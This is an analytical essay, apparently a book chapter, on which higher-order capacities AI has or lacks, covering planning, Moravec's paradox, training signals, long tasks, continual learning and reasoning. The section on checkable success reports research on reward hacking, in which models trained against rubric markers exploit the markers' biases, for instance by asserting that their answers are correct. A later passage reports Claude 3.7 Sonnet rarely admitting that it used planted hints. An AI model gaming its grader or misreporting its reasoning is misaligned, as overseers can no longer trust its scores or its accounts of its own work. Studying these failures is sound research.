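*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets strengths hide weaknesses, and proposes using a family of averages instead. A standard way to build such a family is to raise each score to a power *p*, average the results, and raise that average to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* gets smaller, low scores count for more. GPT-5's ten scores give 57 percent when *p* is 1 and about 49 percent when *p* is ½. As *p* approaches 0, the result falls to zero because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage.

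Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system could score 90 percent and still have a crippling kind of amnesia. But neither approach helps much with planning. Suppose a machine had full marks for everything except planning, where it had none. Its reasoning score would be nine out of ten, its ordinary average 99 percent, and its average with *p* close to 0 about 99 percent. Both averages count planning as just one more ability, but if planning directs the use of the others, a machine without it would be much worse off than these scores indicate.

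### Four criteria

Four features might distinguish a higher-order capacity. A person or machine using it sets goals instead of only receiving them, evaluates other thinking, works without a fixed method or scoring rule, and can transfer the ability from one field to another. The table applies these criteria to four tasks as people do them.

| Task | Sets goals | Evaluates other thinking | No fixed method or scoring rule | Transfers |
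|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing chess | No: the goal is checkmate | Partly: players check their own plans | No: every game has a result | Very little |
| Translating a letter | Hardly: the message is already there | Partly: translators compare versions | Partly: many good versions, some plain errors | Partly: to other kinds of writing |
| Planning a trip | Partly: travellers decide what they want from it | Partly: they weigh one plan against another | Partly: cost has a number, enjoyment doesn't | Partly: to organising other things |
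| Choosing a research problem | Yes | Yes: researchers judge which ideas are promising | Yes: the value may take decades to appear | Partly: good taste in biology is little help in economics |

The order looks about right, but no single criterion is enough. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument, evaluates reasoning by a fixed method. People can recognise a friend's face without being able to write down how they do it, but this doesn't direct or evaluate other thinking. Arithmetic is as useful in baking as in astronomy, but a pocket calculator can do it.

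Setting goals is a matter of degree. A student who proves a theorem her supervisor assigned did not choose the goal, but she is reasoning, and she sets smaller goals along the way. Programs of the 1970s that worked out how to stack blocks also set smaller goals, so doing that can't be enough to make a capacity higher-order. A more informative test is how vague an instruction a system can start from. The model that Mollick told to launch a business had to decide what kind of business, a much larger choice than which block to move next.

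*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy roughly matches goal-setting, and generality roughly matches transfer. But autonomy depends partly on permission. A company might forbid its software to choose its own projects even if the software would be good at choosing them.

Transfer is the weakest of the four tests, since even choosing a research problem only partly passes it. Human expertise often doesn't carry over to new settings. Strong chess players remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but they lose most of that advantage when the pieces are arranged randomly. Transfer is good evidence that a system is general, which strong AI requires, but a capacity can direct other thinking even if it works in only one field.

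Thinking is higher-order, then, when it directs or evaluates other thinking and no fixed method or scoring rule will do. Judgement fits this description almost by definition. Creativity fits when the creator also has to decide what is worth making. Planning fits when a traveller is deciding whether to go to Bucharest, but not when the cities and dates are given. Reasoning fits when a detective is deciding whether she has enough evidence for an arrest, but not when a logician is checking a syllogism, because the logician can follow a rule. So "higher-order" describes only some uses of reasoning and planning, and a machine might take over all the rule-bound uses while leaving the rest to people.

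### Moravec's paradox

In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) gives a reason to distrust any ranking of capacities that puts reasoning near the top. He recalls that researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Their reasoning programs worked about as well as first-year university students, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991, two desk-sized computers could play chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but a robot to find and move the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

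He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains very good at it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still rather bad at it. By his estimate, the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. If he is right, people may rank reasoning highly only because they find it difficult, and the supposedly higher capacities could be the easiest to automate.

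In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) makes a weaker, safer version of the claim, that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the stronger claim, and that it seems true because of which tasks AI researchers find interesting. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices. Suppose there were 100 tasks, with 25 easy for both, 25 hard for both, 25 hard only for people and 25 hard only for machines. Knowing how hard a task was for people would not help you guess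 how hard it was for machines. But somebody who looked only at the last 50 would find that every task that was hard for people was easy for machines, and vice versa.

Narayanan also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when programs became much better at recognising objects. He thinks it matters more whether a field is closed, like chess with its complete set of rules, or open, like law. His distinction is close to the criterion about fixed methods and scoring rules. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician completed with Claude in November 2026 fits his distinction fairly well, because strict rules determine whether a proof is correct.

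The paradox doesn't undermine the criteria themselves, since none of them depends on difficulty. Chess does badly in the table because of what players have to do, and would do just as badly if no computer had ever won a game. But if being higher-order has nothing to do with difficulty, the claim that machines will acquire the higher-order capacities last needs a separate argument.

Some of these capacities are also old. A fox has to decide whether to keep chasing a rabbit or save its strength, and animals have made such choices for a very long time. If Moravec's evolutionary explanation is correct, some kinds of judgement could be hard to automate for the same reason that walking is.

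### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Musser likewise complains that the target for AI has kept moving, and gives chess, Go and chatbots as examples. He adds that the leading AI companies are now trying to erase the boundary between human and machine that others kept redrawing. If critics can relabel every success as mere task automation, no machine could ever count as strong AI, and the separation thesis would be true only by definition.

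Some of the redrawing was reasonable. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter expected that only a generally intelligent program would beat everyone at chess, and Deep Blue's victory showed that winning at chess didn't require general intelligence. But after the event, learning from a result looks much like making an excuse. People can tell the two apart if a critic specifies beforehand the task, the conditions under which the machine will attempt it, what counts as a pass and what a pass would show.

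Test conditions can greatly affect a score. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the third version of Chollet's ARC puzzles with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, but 62.7 percent with the standard software. Anyone who hadn't specified the software in advance could choose either score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the puzzle organisers' caution that even a near-perfect score doesn't prove AGI, because closed puzzles with predictable rules leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world. A critic who accepted that limit before Astra's release isn't changing their standard by repeating it now.

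Criteria set in advance can still be poor ones. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) applies a definition that the consultancy published in August 2025 and concludes that Astra has reached the first of four stages of AGI. But "general" seems the wrong word for a system at that stage, because it works within a specific domain under close supervision.

Forrester also accuses Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write the Hendrycks definition, but he answered claims about Astra with a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Completing eight of them would be strong evidence of general intelligence. He published the list before Astra existed, so he did not design it to exclude Astra. But a critic who has two tests can choose between them after seeing the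 results, so he should also say in advance which one will decide the matter.

Scientists could agree now on a test of how well machines choose research problems. Researchers and machines would each propose problems, and judges would rank the proposals without knowing where they came from. A machine would pass if its proposals ranked at least as high as those of the median working scientist. Like a prize committee, the judges would not need a scoring rule.

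However, developers could train a machine on the judges' past rankings, which would give them a scoring rule of a kind. A critic could then say that choosing research problems no longer meets the criteria for a higher-order capacity, which would make the AI effect part of the definition. To prevent this, the testers should apply the criteria on the day they agree on the test. If nobody has a fixed method or scoring rule for choosing research problems on that day, the capacity counts as higher-order, and it still counts after a machine passes. The testers could guard against narrow preparation by using new judges and an unannounced field.

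## Why these capacities are hard to automate

A capacity that directs other thinking isn't necessarily hard to automate, so anyone who expects machines to acquire the higher-order capacities last has to explain why. In January 2025 the software engineer Steve Newman listed what AI systems still lacked, after talking to people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. The list appeared in Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, which opens with a remark by the AI researcher Jack Morris that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan him a weekend in Boston. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to NDTV.

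Newman's first item was managing complexity, which means keeping track of a large project's details, as a novelist does with a plot. The second was metacognition and dynamic planning, which include noticing that a plan isn't working and changing it. The list also included learning and memory, which let a new employee get to know a job. The other items were making good use of outside information (such as someone's old emails), judgement, and creativity and insight. His group broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last barriers to be overcome.

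People have proposed two kinds of obstacle to automating these capacities. Obstacles of principle would stop any machine, while obstacles of method stop only machines built in a particular way. Some of the proposed obstacles of principle apply to a single capacity: the argument from Gödel's theorem is about reasoning, Ada Lovelace's objection is about creativity, and the doubts of Joseph Weizenbaum and Brian Cantwell Smith are about judgement. Six other obstacles affect several capacities.

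### Knowing more than we can tell

In 1966 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He called such knowledge tacit. People rely on it to recognise a friend's face, for example. Tacit knowledge is hard to program by hand because someone has to put the instructions into words.

The economist David Autor used Polanyi's point in 2014 to explain which work computers had taken over. They took over bookkeeping early because it follows rules that people can write down, unlike managing a team or cleaning a hotel room. Autor saw two ways to automate work that people can't fully explain. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until a simple rule is enough, which Floridi calls enveloping, or they can let a machine learn from examples.

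Learning from examples has worked better than many people expected. Nobody could write complete rules for a tactful letter of condolence, but a language model trained on the many such letters people have written can produce a decent one. By 2026 the same was true of translating, summarising and recognising objects in photographs. Tacit knowledge was therefore an obstacle to one method of automation, writing the rules by hand.

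Judgement can be hard to automate where it leaves few records. An editor's finished pages survive, but usually not the paragraphs she cut or her reasons for cutting them. A manager may sense that a project is going wrong and quietly fix it without writing anything down. Records also show what people did, which isn't always what they should have done, so a model trained on accounts of every merger of the past fifty years could learn to write like the people who arranged the bad ones.

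### Problems without a fixed goal

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) gives six marks of a well-structured problem. First, there is a definite test for any proposed solution. Second, the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between. Third, the solver can represent the possible moves. Fourth, the solver can represent any knowledge that might be useful. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the real world, the solver can predict the effects of each action with complete accuracy. Sixth, all of this takes only a practical amount of computing.

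Designing a house fails nearly all of these conditions. At the start there is no test for telling a good house from a bad one. The architect could consider a geodesic dome or an A-frame, and the possible materials include ice and camel hide. The client will have mentioned a budget, but Simon expects the architect to multiply it by 1.5 or 2.

Simon thought there was no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Even proving a theorem is only partly well structured, because a machine can check a finished proof but an ingenious solver often brings in an idea that was not part of the problem as first stated. An architect never designs a whole house at once. Thinking about the house brings up the heating, and the architect then works on keeping the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside. Simon called the problem of designing the house "well structured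 in the small, but ill structured in the large". He imagined a machine that would work the same way, with a problem solver that took on one small problem at a time and a memory that kept supplying new requirements and ideas. He saw no reason to think that solving ill-structured problems this way would take any new kind of process.

Today's agents work rather like Simon's machine. A language model deals with one part of a job at a time and fetches files or web pages as it needs them. When Mollick told an agent to launch a business, it broke this very vague instruction into smaller jobs, starting with screening 22 ideas. This is strong evidence that open-ended goals are not, in principle, a barrier to automation.

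Simon also described a difficulty that has lasted longer. When a designer solves the parts of a problem separately, a later decision can spoil an earlier one, and by then the designer may have forgotten the reasons for it. He quoted an account of how the British navy had designed a battleship about fifty years earlier. Each department's job was fairly clear, but their requirements overlapped, and some fourteen departments had to settle the final arrangements through compromises at round-table conferences. Newman's "managing complexity" is largely the ability to reconcile such overlapping requirements without conferences.

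### Relevance and common sense

The frame problem began as a technical difficulty that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a red object in a house that is painted blue and then moved to the garden. Suppose a program has one rule for how painting changes an object's colour and another for how moving changes its position. The program can work out that the object is now in the garden but not that it is still blue, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

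Researchers found that they could assume things stay as they were unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is better than the obvious remedy of adding a rule for everything that an action leaves unchanged, which would take nearly 100,000 rules for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. Expressing the assumption in formal logic took years, but the technical problem is now more or less solved.

Philosophers had meanwhile taken up the wider problem of how anyone manages to consider only what is relevant. In 1984 Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, without considering that the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off when this robot has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of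 the walls. They teach a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it sits outside the room, identifying thousands of them and ignoring each one.

Dreyfus argued that no list of rules could solve this problem, because what matters depends on the situation. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now bare. Programmers could write a rule for which facts matter in which situation, but the robot would first have to recognise the situation, which would require knowing which of its features mattered. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts". University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998) attributes a similar argument to Wittgenstein. A rule for recognising plants might mention leaves and bark, so it would need further rules for recognising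 those. Eventually one has to recognise something without a rule, in which case one might have recognised the plant without a rule too.

One reply is that people overlook things too, so a machine that sometimes stops thinking too early is no worse than they are. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how people decide when to stop, which they usually do quite well.

Dreyfus seems to have been right about machines that reason from lists of facts and rules. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, reports that Dreyfus blamed the frame problem partly on the assumption that inner representations of the world must guide intelligent behaviour. Language models may well contain such representations, but nobody writes rules about relevance for them. Training adjusts how strongly each part of the text affects the next word, and a trained model will usually mention the bare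 shelf if the question is about cleaning. So the regress, too, looks like an obstacle only to machines that reason from listed facts and rules.

Language models are still unreliable at judging what is relevant. *ProRAC* (2025) examined their mistakes in problems about the results of actions and found that many resembled the old difficulties of logic-based AI. The models lost track of an object's state, missed indirect effects (when a cup is taken out of a cupboard, a spoon in it comes out too), or ignored conditions in the instructions. Models can find it even harder to decide what to leave out. The one that wrote Mollick's 182-page research paper, for example, could find something relevant to say about every criticism.

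### Success that a machine can check

Newman argued that AI systems do so well on benchmarks because it is easiest to train them on tasks where success is easy to measure. The mechanics of trial-and-error training show why. A common version works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, say eight. They differ because it chooses each word partly at random.
2. A program scores each attempt, perhaps giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
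3. The training software subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
4. The software adjusts the model so that the words in the attempts above the average become slightly more likely, and those in the attempts below it slightly less likely.

If all eight attempts get the same score, every result in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs a score that separates better attempts from worse ones and can be produced repeatedly with little effort.

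A checker can verify every step of a proof, and a computer can run code against a set of tests. But a business strategy may take five years to succeed or fail, and even then the result may have more to do with a competitor's bad luck than with the strategy. The company can't go back and try the alternatives. Its owners may not agree on whether success means a large profit next year or still being in business in 2050.

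Developers can use a stand-in score instead. They often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have another language model mark answers against it. Suppose a rubric for medical advice about a fever gives 5 points for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for a safe dose of medicine and 2 for a reminder to drink fluids. An answer that leaves out only the dose scores 7 out of 10.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such scores to train a small model on medical and science questions. They used either a weak or a strong marker, and had three leading models check the marking. With the weak marker, the training score rose sharply, while the checkers' score improved much less and then levelled off. The checkers unanimously rejected 39 percent of the medical criteria the weak marker had newly credited early in training, and 65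 percent by the end. With the strong marker, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent. When the checkers rejected the weak marker's credit, it was often because the answer contained only one of the two things a criterion asked for.

A better marker didn't solve the whole problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred answers from the model trained with the strong marker, but judges without the rubric preferred those from the original, untrained model. The trained model's answers covered more points that might earn marks, but they were less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded.

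*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple sum:

marker's score = true quality + the marker's biases + random error

Training pushes a model to raise its total score, which may be easier to do by appealing to the marker's biases than by improving the answer. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model learned to state that its answers were correct, and the marker could reward it for saying so. In one training run, all eight attempts earned full marks on 41 percent of the questions, so the rubric could no longer be used to separate good answers from bad ones on those questions. Random scoring errors do less harm because they tend to cancel out over many attempts, which may help explain why *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) concluded that training is robust to mistaken scores.

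Researchers have also found ways to keep stand-in scores useful for longer during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to stop a model from learning the marker's preferences by leaving out some criteria at random. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, build on the observation that recognising a good story is easier than writing one. When a small model wrote several stories and chose the best, its choice was usually better than a story it wrote in a single attempt. They used this to train the model without human ratings or a stronger model as a marker. A frozen copy of the original model compared the new stories in pairs, at first by one criterion. The researchers added another criterion every 100 steps, and the newest always counted for half of the score. With a fixed rubric, the model stopped improving within a few hundred steps, but with the changing rubric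 it was still improving after 1,000. Human readers preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5 percent of the time.

This is good evidence that a model can be trained on a task that has no automatic test. But the stories were compared with a small model's earlier efforts, so the result doesn't show that they were good. The method also depends on judging being easier than producing, as it is with short stories, because readers can tell right away whether they enjoy one. This is much less obvious for business strategies, since a person who could reliably pick the best of eight on paper would already have most of the skill needed to devise one.

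The lack of a score is therefore usually an obstacle to a particular kind of training. Sometimes, though, nobody can say which of two outcomes is better, so no method can provide a score. But then people also have nothing to learn from, so this is no reason to expect machines to do worse than people.

### Long tasks

Long tasks make it harder to learn from a score. In step 4 above, every word in an attempt gets the same push up or down. If an agent takes 200 actions and ruins the job with the 150th, training makes the other 199 a little less likely as well. Working out which actions led to the success or failure is called the credit assignment problem. With enough attempts these errors average out, because good actions turn up more often in successful attempts, but a task that takes a week doesn't allow many attempts.

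The chance of a mistake also grows as a task gets longer. An agent that does each step correctly 99 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of getting through 100 steps without a mistake, and less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 500. Small improvements in reliability can therefore matter a great deal. At 99 percent reliability, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and at 99.9 percent, about 690. This is why *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that tests made up of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

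The calculation assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more likely and that every mistake is fatal. The first assumption is too optimistic about language models, since *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also found that they perform worse when their context contains their own earlier errors. The second is often too strict. For example, the agent that read the agendas of 201 local governments for Mollick's newsletter could have missed one or two without ruining the result.

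Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent makes mistakes in 1 percent of its steps but repairs nine out of ten of them, its chance of completing 100 steps without a lasting error rises from 37 percent to 90 percent. Small models, at least, repair far fewer. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested one on two sets of multi-step tasks, and it made at least one mistake in 79 percent of its runs on the first set and 96 percent on the second. The reported recovery rate was only about 19 percent of faulty steps, which would raise the chance of success in the example above from 37 percent to just 44 percent.

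Stronger models are not necessarily better at finding their own mistakes. In a comparison described in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), the weakest of three models answered 66 percent of questions correctly and corrected 27 percent of its errors without outside help. The strongest answered 94 percent correctly but corrected only 17 percent of its errors, perhaps because they were harder to spot. The survey concludes that finishing a long task increasingly depends on the harness, the software around the model, which can catch failures before they spread. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a harness that saves the state of the work as an agent proceeds. The agent can return to an earlier point and try again with a record of what went wrong, which raised its success rate on long engineering assignments.

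The chance of making a mistake grows with the number of steps in a task, for people as well as machines. People get through long projects by checking their work, and machines could in principle do the same. But checking works only if something reveals the mistake. A proof checker flags an invalid step at once, whereas a traveller who books a flight for the wrong date may not find out until they reach the airport.

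### Learning on the job

In 2023 Newman observed that the tasks AI had mastered were ones an employer could give a new recruit in their first five minutes on the job. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* gives handwriting recognition and reading comprehension as examples. Most jobs become easier after a few months, because people learn where things are, which customers complain and how to interpret their manager's vague deadlines.

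A language model normally stops learning when its training ends. Developers could keep adjusting its connections as it works, but researchers have known since 1989 that training a neural network on something new can overwrite what it learned before. Most agents instead keep notes, which the harness saves in files, and it gives the useful ones back to the model when it starts another task.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests AI agents on 120 projects of five linked assignments each, written by more than 50 professionals. In one project, an engineer's team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent has to compare it with the latest version, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the repairs to the old design, get the result through a security review, and write a notice for customers about faults in chips already sold. It has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best of 17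 systems, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and finished 23.3 percent of the projects, even though it got feedback and a second try whenever it failed.

These results don't necessarily mean that agents learn badly. To pass an assignment, an agent has to meet all of its criteria, about 27 on average, and if it fails one assignment it also fails every later one in the project. Suppose an agent met each criterion 99 percent of the time and never learned anything. It would pass 76 percent of the assignments it reached, which comes to 48 percent of all assignments and 26 percent of projects. Those figures are close to the real ones. Actual mistakes probably come in clusters, so the match may be partly luck, but an agent could get these scores by being very good at everything and still not quite reliable enough for an employer to stop checking its work.

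*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) separates learning from general ability more cleanly. The researchers gave AI systems a stream of 25 puzzles from the first version of Chollet's ARC, each of which came back eight times with new details. A system received a penalty for every wrong answer and every worked example it requested. The researchers then measured how much its penalties fell, compared with the same system without memory.

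A small model that kept its own notes saved nothing on puzzles it had seen before, and a larger one saved about 12 percent, too little to rule out chance. Storing the worked examples and showing them again saved 37 percent for the small model and 44 percent for the larger one. When experts told the larger model to write, test and keep a program for each puzzle, it saved 74 percent, so notes can be very useful when they contain the right information. On new puzzles, however, notes helped little or not at all. Adjusting the small model's connections worked much better, saving 57 percent on familiar puzzles and 29 percent on new ones.

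That success depended on the small model imitating the larger one, which had the experts' advice. Other attempts to adjust the small model's connections, including training by reward, failed. A new employee can learn a lot from an experienced colleague, but also has to learn things that nobody in the office knows yet. The experiment shows that learning after the original training is possible, so the remaining obstacle seems to be one of method, although Newman's group was probably right to expect it to be among the harder ones to overcome.

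### Theorems and small projects

If a machine can prove theorems but can't reliably run a small project, the explanation has to involve something that affects the two tasks differently.

| Obstacle | Proving a given theorem | Running a small project |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Yes: sensing which approach is promising | Yes: sensing that a client is unhappy |
| Ill-structured problem | Partly: the goal is fixed, but ideas can come from anywhere | Yes: the client may not know what they want |
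| Relevance | Yes: any known result might help | Yes: any old email might matter |
| No checkable success | No: a checker can test the proof | Yes: people may disagree about the result for months |
| Long tasks | Partly: there are many steps, but the checker finds mistakes | Yes: a mistake may not show until it is expensive |
| Learning on the job | Slightly: most of what is needed is already in print | Yes: much of what is needed exists only in that office |

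Tacit knowledge and relevance matter about equally in both jobs, so they explain little of the difference. The lack of a way to check success explains the most. Without one, the machine has no good score to train on and no way to detect its mistakes during the job, which makes long tasks much riskier. The need to learn on the job comes second, because training couldn't have covered a particular client's habits. An unclear goal adds to both problems, since a machine can't check its work against a goal that the client hasn't settled.

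A mathematician who commented on Newman's essay objected that anyone who settled a great conjecture would have to show judgement, memory and insight. If that is also true of machines, they have developed these capacities, but only where they could practise against a reliable test. But a person completed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and may have supplied some of the judgement.

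If how hard a task is to automate depends mostly on whether the results can be checked, machines should be good at large projects with thorough tests and weaker in the parts of mathematics where no checker can help, such as deciding which theorems are worth proving. Language models were doing a large share of software work by 2026, which fits the first prediction.

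## Reasoning: from chess to the Riemann hypothesis

Reasoning means working out what follows from what one knows or assumes. Computers have done simple kinds of reasoning by following rules since the 1950s. The harder question for the separation thesis is whether machines can do the parts of reasoning that have no rules, such as deciding which line of argument to pursue or finding the idea that makes a proof possible.

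### Chess as a failed test

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that only a generally intelligent program would beat everyone at chess. He imagined asking such a program for a game and hearing that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, and it could do nothing except play chess. It chose its moves roughly like this:

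1. From the current position, it worked through its own possible moves, the replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on, usually six to eight moves ahead for each side.
2. It gave each position at the end of a line a score, using a formula that took account of the pieces left, the safety of the kings and many other features.
3. It worked backwards, assuming that it would always choose the move with the highest score and that its opponent would always choose the one with the lowest.
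4. It played the move that came out best.

Suppose one move allows replies worth +3 and −5 to the machine, while another allows replies worth +1 and 0. A good opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the machine, so the first move counts as −5 and the second as 0, and the machine plays the second. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, a machine needs much less of the broad understanding that Hofstadter had assumed a player needs to know which moves deserve attention.

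Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, explains that a mathematical problem sometimes requires a new concept, whereas a chess player calculates with concepts learned from earlier games and no single position requires a new one. One example is the problem of covering a chessboard with dominoes when two diagonally opposite corner squares are missing. Each domino covers two neighbouring squares, and 62 squares remain. Every attempt fails, but you learn very little from each failure because so many other arrangements remain. The solution is to think about colour. The missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work.

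Searching blindly for a proof is also hopeless. If a proof has ten steps, with a hundred choices at each, there are 100<sup>10</sup> possible paths. A machine as fast as Deep Blue would need about 16,000 years to look at them all.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could match a human mathematician, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in 1989. The argument relies on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them.

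1. If a formal system includes basic arithmetic and never proves a contradiction, there is a sentence that it cannot prove. The sentence means, in effect, "this system cannot prove this sentence", so it is true.
2. Suppose a machine could prove exactly the statements about arithmetic that a human mathematician can prove. The machine follows fixed rules, so it amounts to a formal system.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that this system's unprovable sentence is true.
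4. The machine cannot prove that sentence.
5. The mathematician can therefore prove something that the machine cannot, which contradicts step 2. The same reasoning applies to any machine.

The usual reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made early on, is that step 3 assumes too much. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. The machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent. Since the system is supposed to match everything the mathematician can prove, this means knowing that one's own mathematical reasoning will never lead to a contradiction, which nobody knows. Gottlob Frege, for example, spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction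 in it in 1902.

Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they would accept on careful reflection. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because mathematicians would still need to know that the methods they rely on in that reflection are consistent. The argument also has little to do with ordinary mathematics. Nearly everything mathematicians prove follows from a short list of standard axioms, which a machine can use as well as a person can.

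### How current models reason

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each word it produces, which may not be enough for a hard question if it has to answer at once. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can spread the work over many words and use its earlier results. To multiply 47 by 36, it can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and that 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 1,692.

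At first people had to ask models for their reasoning steps. Developers then trained models to produce better steps by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this training had raised a model's score on the AIME, a competition for strong American school students, from 15.6 to 71 percent. Every answer in the competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it instantly. As training went on, the model wrote longer chains of reasoning and began to go back over its own steps.

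Writing out steps helps a model solve a problem, but the steps are not a reliable record of how it reached its answer, because they may leave out part of the work. In 2025 Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about a quarter of the time.

In mathematics, a proof checker can make up for this. Lean is a programming language in which people or machines can write a proof precisely enough for software to check. A small part of the software, the kernel, checks every step against basic logical rules. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Lean can't check whether the statement being proved is the one mathematicians care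 about, so somebody has to do that separately.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, solved a problem from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem was to find all positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b* and *b<sup>n</sup>* + *a* is the same for every large enough *n*. The only solution is *a* = *b* = 1. The main step in AlphaProof's proof was to consider remainders after division by *ab* + 1. For example, if *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, then *ab* + 1 is 7. When *n* is 5, the two numbers are 35 and 245, and 7 divides both. When *n* is 6, they are 67 and 731, and 7 divides neither. The remainders repeat every six steps, so the greatest common divisor never becomes constant.

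In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh compares this with his own solution. He began, as number theorists usually do, with remainders after division by a prime number, and some algebra led him to *ab* + 1. AlphaProof went straight to *ab* + 1. Venkatesh doesn't know why, though he suggests that it may in effect have tried many numbers to see which one made the problem simpler. A student who wrote the same proof would probably get credit for insight, but the proof alone doesn't show whether AlphaProof had any.

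### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as evidence that language models only seem to reason. The researchers tested models on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. A model had to list all the moves, and a simulator checked them.

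On easy puzzles, models that answered directly did as well as or better than models that first wrote out their reasoning. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more. They did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when the researchers told them the procedure for solving it.

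A reply by Alex Lawsen, which started as a joke and listed Claude as an author, pointed out that some of the larger puzzles about crossing a river in a small boat had no solution, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that could not be solved. It also argued that the longest lists of moves would not fit within the models' output limits, and that models did well when asked for a short program to print the moves. A Spanish team repeated the tests that summer. When the team left out the unsolvable river crossings, models solved very large ones, but the models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs.

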